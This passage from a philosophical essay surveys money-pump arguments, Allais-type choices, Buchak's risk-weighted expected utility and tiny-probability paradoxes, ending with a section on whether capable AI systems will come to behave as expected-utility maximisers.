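The sophisticated chooser knows she would switch to Bangkok after heads. For her, refusing to pay means a 0.5 chance of Bangkok, and she prefers a 0.4 chance of Cardiff minus a penny, so she pays. But whatever happens, she ends up a penny worse off than if she had refused both offers. The naive chooser avoids this certain loss but gets a prospect she likes less than the one she planned for. Only the resolute chooser gets the prospect all three wanted at the start.

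This pump works when mixing in a third option reverses someone's preference. Independence also forbids the mixing from making her indifferent, and Gustafsson covers that case by assuming completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument, which doesn't depend on anybody losing a penny. It has two main premises:

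1. Only consequences matter, so in a series of choices one should end up with the prospect one would select if one could choose among whole plans at once.
2. At each point in the series, one should choose as one would if the problem began there.

Under premise 1, the traveller should end up with a 0.4 chance of Cardiff, but under premise 2 she should take Bangkok after heads, which gives her a 0.5 chance of Bangkok overall. She can't do both, so Hammond concluded that rational preferences must satisfy independence. If the premises apply to every possible series of choices, rational preferences must also be complete and transitive.

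A resolute chooser rejects premise 2, since she holds that what she could have done earlier, or planned to do, may affect what she should do now. A sophisticated chooser accepts premise 2, so if she violates independence, she must reject premise 1. Gustafsson's pumps use a version of premise 2, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, but they replace premise 1 with the weaker principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

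The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice. Gauthier argued for sticking to a plan on the grounds that following it can still be better than never having adopted it. After heads, the resolute traveller has a 0.8 chance of Cardiff, while a sophisticated one would have the same chance but be a penny poorer. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the toss, but that after heads the resolute traveller's alternative is Bangkok, which she prefers. He holds that it is irrational to choose against what one prefers, all things considered.

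She might avoid this by changing her preferences when she adopts the plan. Gustafsson says she would then be conceding his point, since she could escape the pump only by giving up the preferences he was criticising. She might make herself unable to abandon the plan, but that would be an extra option, and the company could charge for it. Or she might care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having made a plan doesn't give her a reason to follow it.

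The economist Mark Machina thought that options no longer available can matter. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose one. The coin selects Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, though she would want to toss a coin if the problem began at this point. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. This seems right about the mother, but it doesn't help with the traveller, who may care only about where she goes.

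Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute chooser can't be exploited. But in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. He suggests that rationality is a local requirement on actions, not a global one. On this view, we should assess the traveller's choice after heads by itself. If each of her choices was rational when she made it, it is less clear why a loss spread over several of them should count against her.

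The philosopher Johanna Thoma similarly objects that Hammond's two premises rest on different ideas of what an agent is trying to achieve. Premise 1 makes sense if the traveller's ends are fixed by her preferences over the prospects open to her at the start, and premise 2 makes sense if they are fixed by what she prefers at each moment. Neither idea supports both premises. Gustafsson asks why we can't accept both, since they never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility. He says that if the traveller's preferences force her to violate one of them, that only shows that she is irrational. But his reply assumes that both standards apply to her, and a resolute chooser rejects one of them.

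### Continuity

In Gustafsson's example, someone who violates continuity prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Suppose she holds a ticket that almost certainly yields two bars but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death. A trader offers to remove the risk for a penny, and she pays. She would pay the same penny if the chance were one in a trillion, or any smaller chance above zero. The trader can therefore collect a fixed amount while giving her as little as he likes in return.

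But she does get something for her penny, because had she kept it, she might have died, though she would almost certainly have been a penny better off. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". To reach his conclusion, he needs the further principle that it is irrational to make a fixed payment when one is *arbitrarily likely* to get nothing for it. He thinks this principle is compelling, though perhaps less so than the principle that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free.

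Gustafsson also gives a reason to think that no true pump exists against agents who violate continuity. Some agents always try first to reduce the chance of the worst outcome, and consider the next worst only to break ties. Their preferences violate continuity but can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no series of trades leads them to a sure loss.

Someone might say that death is infinitely worse than missing a candy bar, so paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk of death seems reasonable. Gustafsson replies that this person should then pay *any* finite amount to reduce the risk by any amount, which seems fanatical. He allows that infinite differences in preference might justify such behaviour, and that his argument is compelling only for agents who have no such differences, or none that rationality permits. But ruling out such differences is a large part of what continuity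 does, so the argument does little to show that they are irrational.

### Whether the fault is the loss

If violating the axioms is wrong because of the loss itself, the norm is hypothetical. It applies to agents because they want to avoid losing things they value. Omohundro's early argument about AI fits this reading, since he claimed that systems whose preferences violate the axioms have vulnerabilities that make them lose resources without benefit. Nearly every agent will mind the loss, because the trader takes something the agent cares about. But the norm applies only if the agent might also meet such a trader. A hermit with cyclic preferences about sugar may never meet one, and so may never lose anything because of those preferences.

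An agent who might face a money pump still needn't satisfy the axioms, because she can avoid the loss in other ways. The second traveller can be resolute, and the owner of the egg can follow Thornley's policy. Either could also refuse to deal with anyone who makes suspicious offers. And if someone cares a great deal about her unusual preferences, keeping them may be worth losing an occasional penny.

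A sure loss isn't always a sign of irrationality. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to these two people, each of whom may be acting rationally even though they do badly together. Gustafsson objects that the prisoners do badly because they want different things, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout.

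Gustafsson also has to explain why expected-utility maximisers can avoid certain losses themselves. Suppose a trader offers someone an endless series of ever larger sums of money. She can stop at any time and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must return it all and pay a fee. It seems that she should always accept the next offer, but then she is certain to lose money. Gustafsson answers that if she looks ahead, she can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because accepting the first would then mean paying the fee.

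Many philosophers think instead that the loss is only a sign of something already wrong with the agent. David Lewis, writing about Dutch books (the equivalent of money pumps for credences), pointed out that one can refuse to do business with a sneaky bookmaker. He thought the real fault was holding contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not it is risky. On this reading the norm could be categorical, since an agent can contradict itself whatever it wants and whoever it meets.

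Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, notes that people with cyclic preferences can escape exploitation while remaining irrational, and argues that this holds even if the trader makes all the offers at once. If so, the threat of exploitation can't be what makes them irrational. By contrast, according to Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi thought that arguments from sure loss are categorically valid when they concern a single time, but have no force when they concern a series of choices. That would rule out all the pumps described above. Rabinowicz rejects Levi's view, and denies that arguments of this kind show that the constraints are inherently rational.

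Lewis's diagnosis fits a cycle of preferences fairly well. The sugar drinker values one lump above two when she compares them directly, and below two when she compares them by way of three. But the second traveller can deny that she is valuing the same thing in two ways. Before the toss she compares two risky prospects, and after heads one of her options is certain. To say that this difference shouldn't matter, we need Hammond's premise 2 or something like it. The owner of the egg hasn't ranked the egg and the album, so she has no opinion about them to contradict.

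Gustafsson instead holds that if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which traders she happens to meet. This makes the norm categorical, so it applies even to the hermit. But people don't usually judge other commitments so strictly. Suppose someone promises to visit her mother on Sunday and to be home by six, and would have to break one of these promises only if a bridge closed. If the bridge stays open and she keeps both promises, it isn't obvious that she did anything wrong by making them.

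## Risk, tiny probabilities and the rivals to expected utility

The second traveller's preferences about Cardiff and Bangkok violated independence. Many people have similar preferences about money, and some philosophers think they are perfectly rational. If these philosophers are right, a rational agent may follow some other rule, so expected-utility maximisation doesn't bind every agent.

### The Allais choices

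In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.1 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The second is between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.1 chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people prefer the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 0.1 chance of $5 million in the second.

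No utility function fits both preferences. Since the zero point is arbitrary, let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, a and b.

1. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble requires a > 0.89a + 0.1b. Subtracting 0.89a from both sides gives 0.11a > 0.1b.
2. Preferring the long shot for $5 million requires 0.1b > 0.11a.

These contradict each other, whatever a and b are. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets up the choices with a number drawn at random from 1 to 100, which makes it easier to see where the conflict comes from:

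| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Long shot for $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Long shot for $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If the number is above 11, the two options within each choice pay the same amount. If it is 11 or below, the two choices offer the same prizes. Savage's counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, requires us to ignore whatever two options have in common. Someone who takes the sure million should therefore take the long shot for $1 million too.

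People who make the Allais choices can explain why. The sure million guarantees far more than the mixed gamble, whereas both long shots will probably pay nothing, so one might as well try for the larger prize. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, reports a 1968 study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people which of two written arguments was more logical. About 40% of the subjects had made the Allais choices, but 80% preferred the argument for those choices in one experiment and 50% in another. As Ahmed notes, a mismatch between theory and practice may be irrelevant to a norm, but these results make it harder to defend the sure-thing principle just by saying it is obvious.

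The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to preferences that seem to conflict with expected-utility theory: reject the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choices so that the preferences fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory and proposes a replacement.

### Buchak's risk function

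In expected-utility theory, someone who avoids risks with money must value each further dollar less than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than toss a coin for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but won't give up a guaranteed cup without the chance of a very large gain. Expected-utility theory can represent her preference only by assigning the second cup less utility than the first.

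The economist Matthew Rabin found another problem with this account. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility adds a third ingredient to credence and utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains it in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) by first rewriting ordinary expected utility. Put an option's possible utilities in order from worst to best, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Its expected utility is then the guaranteed minimum plus each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much:

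EU = u₁ + P(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Buchak applies a risk function, r, to each of these probabilities:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function must increase with p, from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, we get expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter, so the agent gives more weight to worse outcomes. She still believes that a fair coin is fair. The function represents how much a possible gain matters to her when she might not get it.

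With r(p) = p², and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the Allais options score as follows:

| | Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Long shot for $1 million | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Long shot for $5 million | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.2 |

An agent with this risk function therefore prefers the sure million in the first choice and the long shot for $5 million in the second. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would try for $5 million both times.

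Buchak also has a representation theorem, which replaces the sure-thing principle with weaker conditions, including one that applies only among options that rank the possible states in the same order from worst to best. Preferences that satisfy her axioms determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique up to its scale and zero point. Her rule therefore has the same kind of formal support as expected utility, though her theorem's support, like that of expected utility's, is only as justified as its axioms.

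Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg doubt that Buchak's theory explains the Allais preferences. They argue that people value money for what it may lead to, so $1 million is itself a gamble over ways one's life might go, and Buchak's formula has to be applied to those final outcomes. They replaced each prize with a bell curve of utilities centred on 0, 1 or 2. Once the curves had a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ gave the Allais pattern. Buchak replies that the curves should be lopsided, because $1 million mainly makes the worst lives less likely, and that suitable lopsided curves restore the pattern. She adds that people asked about the Allais choices probably treat the prizes as final outcomes. If so, their reasoning about minimums makes sense for the choices they think they face, which is all her argument requires.

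### Can expected utility absorb the attitude?

The simplest way to reconcile the Allais preferences with expected utility is to say that winning nothing is worse if one could have had $1 million for certain, because one would regret the choice. This may be true of some people, but others might have these preferences without expecting any regret.

Pettigrew proposes a more systematic method in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He assigns utilities to pairs, each made up of an outcome and the act that led to it, so $1 million from the mixed gamble and $1 million for certain count as different outcomes. In the mixed gamble, with r(p) = p², Buchak's rule effectively gives $1 million a weight of 0.9801 − 0.01 = 0.9701, although its probability is 0.89. Pettigrew's method therefore gives $1 million from that gamble a utility of 0.9701 ÷ 0.89 = 1.09, and $5 million from it a utility of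 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same as its score under Buchak's rule.

Pettigrew argues that it is reasonable to care about such pairs. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which someone would rather a firing squad killed a prisoner than kill him herself. If it is reasonable for her to care how the prisoner dies, perhaps it is also reasonable for her to care how she gets her money.

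Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, objects that Pettigrew's utilities don't give a stable ranking of the pairs. In the mixed gamble, $5 million gets a utility of 0.2 and $1 million gets 1.09, so $5 million ranks lower. Subtracting 1 from each of the original utilities represents the same preferences, but $5 million then gets 0.1 and $1 million gets 0, which reverses the order. Buchak concludes that the new numbers mix up how much someone values an outcome with how she weighs risk. This seems right if utilities are meant to describe what the agent cares about, but it matters less to someone who only wants a formula that fits the agent's choices.

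This dispute matters less than one might expect to whether a universal norm holds. Pettigrew thinks that everybody should maximise expected utility, but he also accepts the preferences that Buchak's theory permits. If he is right, the norm still binds everyone, but it no longer requires someone who takes the sure million to take the long shot for $1 million as well.

Pettigrew also argues that an option's value should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that only expectations are good estimates. Buchak illustrates the argument with an agent, Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². One bet yields 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and another yields 100 if it lands tails. Rhoda values each bet at 25, while an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50. However the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other nothing, so Rhoda's squared errors total 75² + 25²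 = 6,250 and the maximiser's total 50² + 50² = 5,000.

Buchak answers that Rhoda cares more about errors about bad outcomes than errors about good ones, and that decision theory needs a ranking of options, not a forecast of what each will yield. She still considers it a drawback that her theory can't treat agents as aiming at accurate estimates in this sense.

### Covering one's ears

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that Buchak's agents can make bad decisions when they face a series of choices. In one version of the problem, Rhoda is about to choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble. A friend who has seen the number offers her a dollar to let him tell her whether it is above 11.

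1. If it is above 11, both options pay $1 million.
2. If it isn't, the mixed gamble now gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to Rhoda. She would take it over the sure million, which is worth 1.
3. Rhoda can see this coming. For her, agreeing to listen means getting the mixed gamble plus a dollar, worth about 0.99.
4. She therefore refuses the dollar, covers her ears and takes the sure million.

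But she could have listened, taken the dollar and still chosen the sure million, which would have left her a dollar richer whatever the number was. She would also refuse the information if it were simply free. An expected-utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid free information, because on average it can only improve her choice.

Buchak replies that if Rhoda is a single agent extended over time, she can choose resolutely, as the second traveller could, and get both the million and the dollar. If she is instead a series of selves, the one who decides whether to listen can't choose for the one who later picks an option, so the sure million plus a dollar was never available to either of them. Buchak accepts that her theory rules out holding both that agents should treat their later choices as fixed and that rationality also applies to their choices as a whole.

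The refusal of information is still awkward. It is easier to accept that Rhoda may weigh risks in her own way than that a rational person might pay not to know something relevant to her decision.

Briggs also complains that Rhoda can't simplify her decisions as easily as an expected-utility maximiser can. Someone buying a frozen yogurt might not know whether it is cursed, or whether it comes with a free topping. An expected-utility maximiser can average over everything that might happen if there is a topping, and treat the result as a single outcome. Rhoda can group outcomes like this only if they sit next to each other in her ranking, as the cursed ones do. Buchak grants that this makes some decisions harder for Rhoda, but suggests that one should be thinking about the curse anyway.

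### What happens in the long run

Another argument for expected utility appeals to averages. Suppose Rhoda values each dollar equally, and someone offers her an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. She values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 and turns it down. If she could commit to a hundred independent bets of this kind, her average total gain would be $5,000, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a net loss. By her rule, the package is worth about $4,150, so she should accept it.

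Thoma's *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019) uses such considerations to argue that Buchak's theory isn't a real alternative to expected-utility theory. On common assumptions about choice over time, rational agents consider whole courses of action instead of single bets, and Buchak's rule then recommends roughly what expected-utility theory does. If agents may consider bets one at a time, Buchak's theory no longer seems to describe a steady attitude to risk, because what Rhoda does depends on how she groups her choices.

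This is a serious problem for Rhoda if her life consists of many small bets. But averages don't always favour expected utility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* with a bet that pays back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. If utility is proportional to money, someone who maximises expected utility will stake everything she has on every round. After ten rounds she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having 59,049 times her original money and is otherwise penniless, and her chance of losing everything rises with each further round.

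The long-run argument therefore works best for an agent who faces many similar bets, none of them large enough to ruin it and few of them likely to go wrong together. An insurance company is in roughly this position, but a householder deciding whether to insure her only house can't expect her luck to average out. The argument also assumes that the agent wants a high total in the long run, so it supports at most a hypothetical norm, which binds only agents who want that.

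### The devil's offers

Options that offer a tiny probability of enormous value pose a different challenge. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payout (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, and so on), so the average is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

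If each further dollar matters less than the last, the game can have a modest expected utility. But if the payoffs are 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility, its expected utility is infinite. Someone who values the game infinitely would prefer even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it to any ordinary prize, which violates continuity. Expected-utility theory also can't rank the game below a version that always pays one unit more, because both have infinite expected utility. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing such games outcome by outcome and averaging the differences, which correctly favours the version that pays more.

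*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) shows that the problem also arises in finite games and for theories other than expected utility. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

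| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a good one, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such prospects must have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite payoff for which it would be better to take that chance than to have the original payoff for certain.
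- Timidity: in some cases, a tiny reduction in the probability of a payoff is so bad that no increase in its size could make up for it, however small we require the reduction to be.
- Non-transitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always offer a payoff large enough to make the next trade an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

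An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if her utility for years of life has no upper limit and timid if it has one. The same is true of agents who follow Buchak's theory, such as Rhoda. She values an outcome of utility u with probability p at p² × u. If u has no limit, this value can be as large as we like, however small p is, provided it is above zero. Because Rhoda cares more about bad outcomes, she demands a larger payoff from the devil, but she still trades.

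### The price of each way out

The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility. If the axioms apply to games with infinitely many outcomes, they require such a limit, since otherwise we could construct a St Petersburg game that violates continuity. This is a surprisingly strong requirement for a theory that was supposed to leave people's ends alone. By this standard, people are irrational if they always regard a chance of saving 2,000 lives, or 2 million, or any larger number, as exactly as good as twice that chance of saving half as many.

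A limit also has strange effects on someone who is close to it. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring a person very near her limit. She must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. One gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds a second to the misery on tails. She may have to choose the first, because the extra years add less utility than the extra second takes away.

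If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, choices depend on what has happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians are almost sure that its past was as good as its present. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit and further benefits add little value, so the second policy could rank higher.

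Instead of limiting utility, we could ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. In the simplest version, we ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. If we describe the outcomes in enough detail, they all fall below the threshold and we ignore them all.

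Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, and counting even those when breaking ties. This avoids the problem of description, but it makes too much depend on the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one good life just above it, even if the probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent. And if the threshold is 0.00001, we should still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, which hardly seems less reckless.

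We might instead accept recklessness, since our intuitions about huge numbers are poor and, in real life, anyone who offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happiness is probably lying. But recklessness conflicts with a very plausible principle, that if one option is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better option. Suppose someone has a ticket for one St Petersburg game, with payoffs in utility, and could swap it for a ticket to a second, independent game. She would rather have the second ticket than any amount her own game could pay, so by the principle the second ticket is better than hers. But the two tickets are alike, so the same reasoning shows that hers is better than the second.

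Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for any reckless theory, assuming only transitivity and the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They also show that reckless agents will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. This is close to Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God's existence, however unlikely, because eternal life would be infinitely valuable. Reckless agents who give up expected utility still can't avoid that reasoning unless they consider the infinite payoff impossible.

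Anyone who rejects transitivity to escape all this has given up expected utility as well. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead treats decision theory as a tool that people may use or put aside, and can sometimes violate without being irrational. If it leads to paradox when values are huge, he counts that against the theory.

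### One attitude to risk or several

Expected-utility theorists allow people to differ in how cautious they are with money. But they think that once we know how much an agent values each outcome, there is only one acceptable way to combine those values with her credences. The best argument for this is that only one number will come up in Allais's draw. If it is 11 or below, what the agent would have won had it been 50 seems irrelevant. Someone who does let this matter can end up choosing not to hear information that bears on her decision.

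The case for permitting several attitudes to risk starts with Buchak's view that the means-end rule lets agents decide how to weigh the size of a possible success against its chance. The cautious coffee drinker and someone who would toss the coin may enjoy coffee equally and agree about the odds, and it is hard to say what either has overlooked. On this view, what an agent would have won on another number does matter, because she is choosing among whole gambles and cares how bad and how good each one could be.

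People can also differ over what to do when they don't know the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both preferences, but they make sense for someone who considers every possible mixture and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other proposed rules, under which an agent judges a bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, or may choose any option that is best on at least one mixture.

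If rationality permits only one attitude to risk, expected-utility maximisation can still be a universal norm, but its defenders must explain what is wrong with the cautious coffee drinker without assuming the sure-thing principle. If rationality permits several, the norm binds only agents who are neutral about risk in Buchak's sense. Other agents would still face constraints under Buchak's own theory, which is meant to apply to all agents, each with their own risk function, and requires complete and transitive preferences.

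Someone who doubts even that much might accept only that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Expected-utility maximisers and Buchak's agents both follow this principle. It would rule out covering one's ears to avoid a dollar only if listening and then taking the sure million counts as one of Rhoda's options. It has no bearing on whether she should prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble.

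## Whether capable AI systems will maximise expected utility

Rationality may leave agents free to weigh risks as Rhoda does, or to have no view about how dance compares with medicine. Capable AI systems might still all end up maximising expected utility, if agents that do anything else waste resources and something eventually removes the waste. This prediction about their behaviour depends on how much the waste harms them and who or what would stop it, not on whether behaving differently would be irrational.

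### How the waste might disappear

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives a short version of the argument. An agent whose preferences among three cities form a cycle will drive in circles, using up time and energy. Other agents can take advantage of such preferences, so markets push their participants towards rationality, and natural selection does the same to species. But markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses and remove them, provided this didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concludes that in the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent.

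He takes this limit from the expected-utility theorem. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of his prediction, points out that the theorem doesn't directly imply that anything would drive an AI to become a maximiser. An AI would first have to notice its losses, care about them, and find that changing its preferences was the best remedy. The assessment also notes that some people don't want to improve themselves in this way.

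The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky relies less on self-improvement. His argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, has three steps:

1. Incoherent preferences lead to behaviour that is plainly worse, by the agent's own lights, than something else it could have done. An agent that goes round such a cycle by taxi, at $50 a ride, has spent $150 to stay where it was.
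2. Strong optimisation tends to remove such behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute. The optimisation could come from programmers, from training or from the agent itself. Nobody has to recognise the taxi rides as a violation of transitivity, as long as somebody notices that $150 has gone.
3. After enough optimisation, people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in the agent's behaviour, so they should reason about it as if it were coherent.

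Yudkowsky limits this conclusion to incoherence that people could detect, because he accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computing power. Suppose we ask a system how likely a theorem is to be true, and it answers 60%. We then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, and it answers 70%, because considering the lemma led it to a way to prove the theorem. These answers are incoherent, since two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, but no reasoner with limited time could have considered every useful lemma in advance. Yudkowsky claims that if people can predict a harmful incoherence, the agent has enough computing power to remove it.

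He also mentions several ways the argument could fail. Some incoherences might do the agent no harm. Developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and then stop it from improving itself. There might also be an undiscovered theory that is better than expected utility.

This waste can occur without an exploiter. Arbital's other explainer describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would have saved three people. The machine would have saved two more lives for $900,000 less. If no single price per life fits all his spending decisions, he could save more people by spending the same money differently, apart from complications with options too large for his budget.

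Nobody has tricked Robert, and an AI with a limited supply of money, time or computing power could lose what it values in the same way. But the example only shows that an agent trying to get as much of something as possible must trade off its resources at a consistent rate, not how it should treat risk. Rhoda would spend Robert's budget just as efficiently if she knew how many lives each option would save.

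### Bales's three premises

Bales reconstructs the argument with three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at cognitive work:

- Exploitability: violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if maximising expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

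The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms and so behave as if maximising expected utility. The informativeness premise, if true, would make that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises.

The argument from exploitability fails for the continuity axiom, because Gustafsson's argument falls short of a true money pump. Bales also doubts that every capable system would avoid paying a fixed price to escape ever smaller risks. Suppose an AI promotes wellbeing and counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay something to reduce any chance of it. A fraudster could promise the AI infinite value for £100, but the AI would have to consider whether the fraudster was lying and whether it had a better use for the money.

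Bales thinks a more modest argument could survive this. One could use a formal model without continuity, though we might learn little about behaviour from it, or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. He also suspects that an exploitability argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. Thornley denies that it does.

The claim that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility is uninformative by itself, for the reason the fruit trader illustrated. The AI researcher Rohin Shah applied this point to AI in 2018. Even a robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that rewards twitching, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any sense that would worry us. To predict what an AI will do, we have to restrict both the utility functions and the credences it might have, since strange enough beliefs could also explain any action.

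We might get those restrictions by studying how current training methods shape AI systems, or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple goals. But the original argument was attractive because it seemed to work without such knowledge. Bales suggests that once we have this knowledge, we may learn more about an AI from it than from the expected-utility model.

### Whether immunity is worth the cost

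The argument that capable AI systems will avoid being exploitable is that developers work hard to make AI more capable, keep the systems that perform best, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. If exploitability makes a system less capable, these practices should reduce it. Bales agrees that they probably would, but not that they would eliminate it.

Company boards also face strong competitive pressure, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely do them much harm, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

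An AI with a similar cycle loses nothing to exploiters unless someone knows about the cycle, wants to exploit it and has the means. If the cycle concerns a rare mineral, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. People usually exploit one another in other ways. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than others, and governments threaten force. An agent that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to all of these.

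Bales accepts that AI systems might differ from people here, because an adversary with access to a system's source code might find its incoherences more easily. Events could also lead an agent round a cycle without any adversary, as Robert's case suggests. Bales replies that this gives the agent reason to remove only the incoherences likely to cause trouble in this way.

Immunity also takes effort and computation. Improving an AI's understanding of the stock market might protect it better than putting the same effort into making its preferences coherent. And if a decision depends on 100 separate yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations (more than 10³⁰), too many for a system to consider one at a time.

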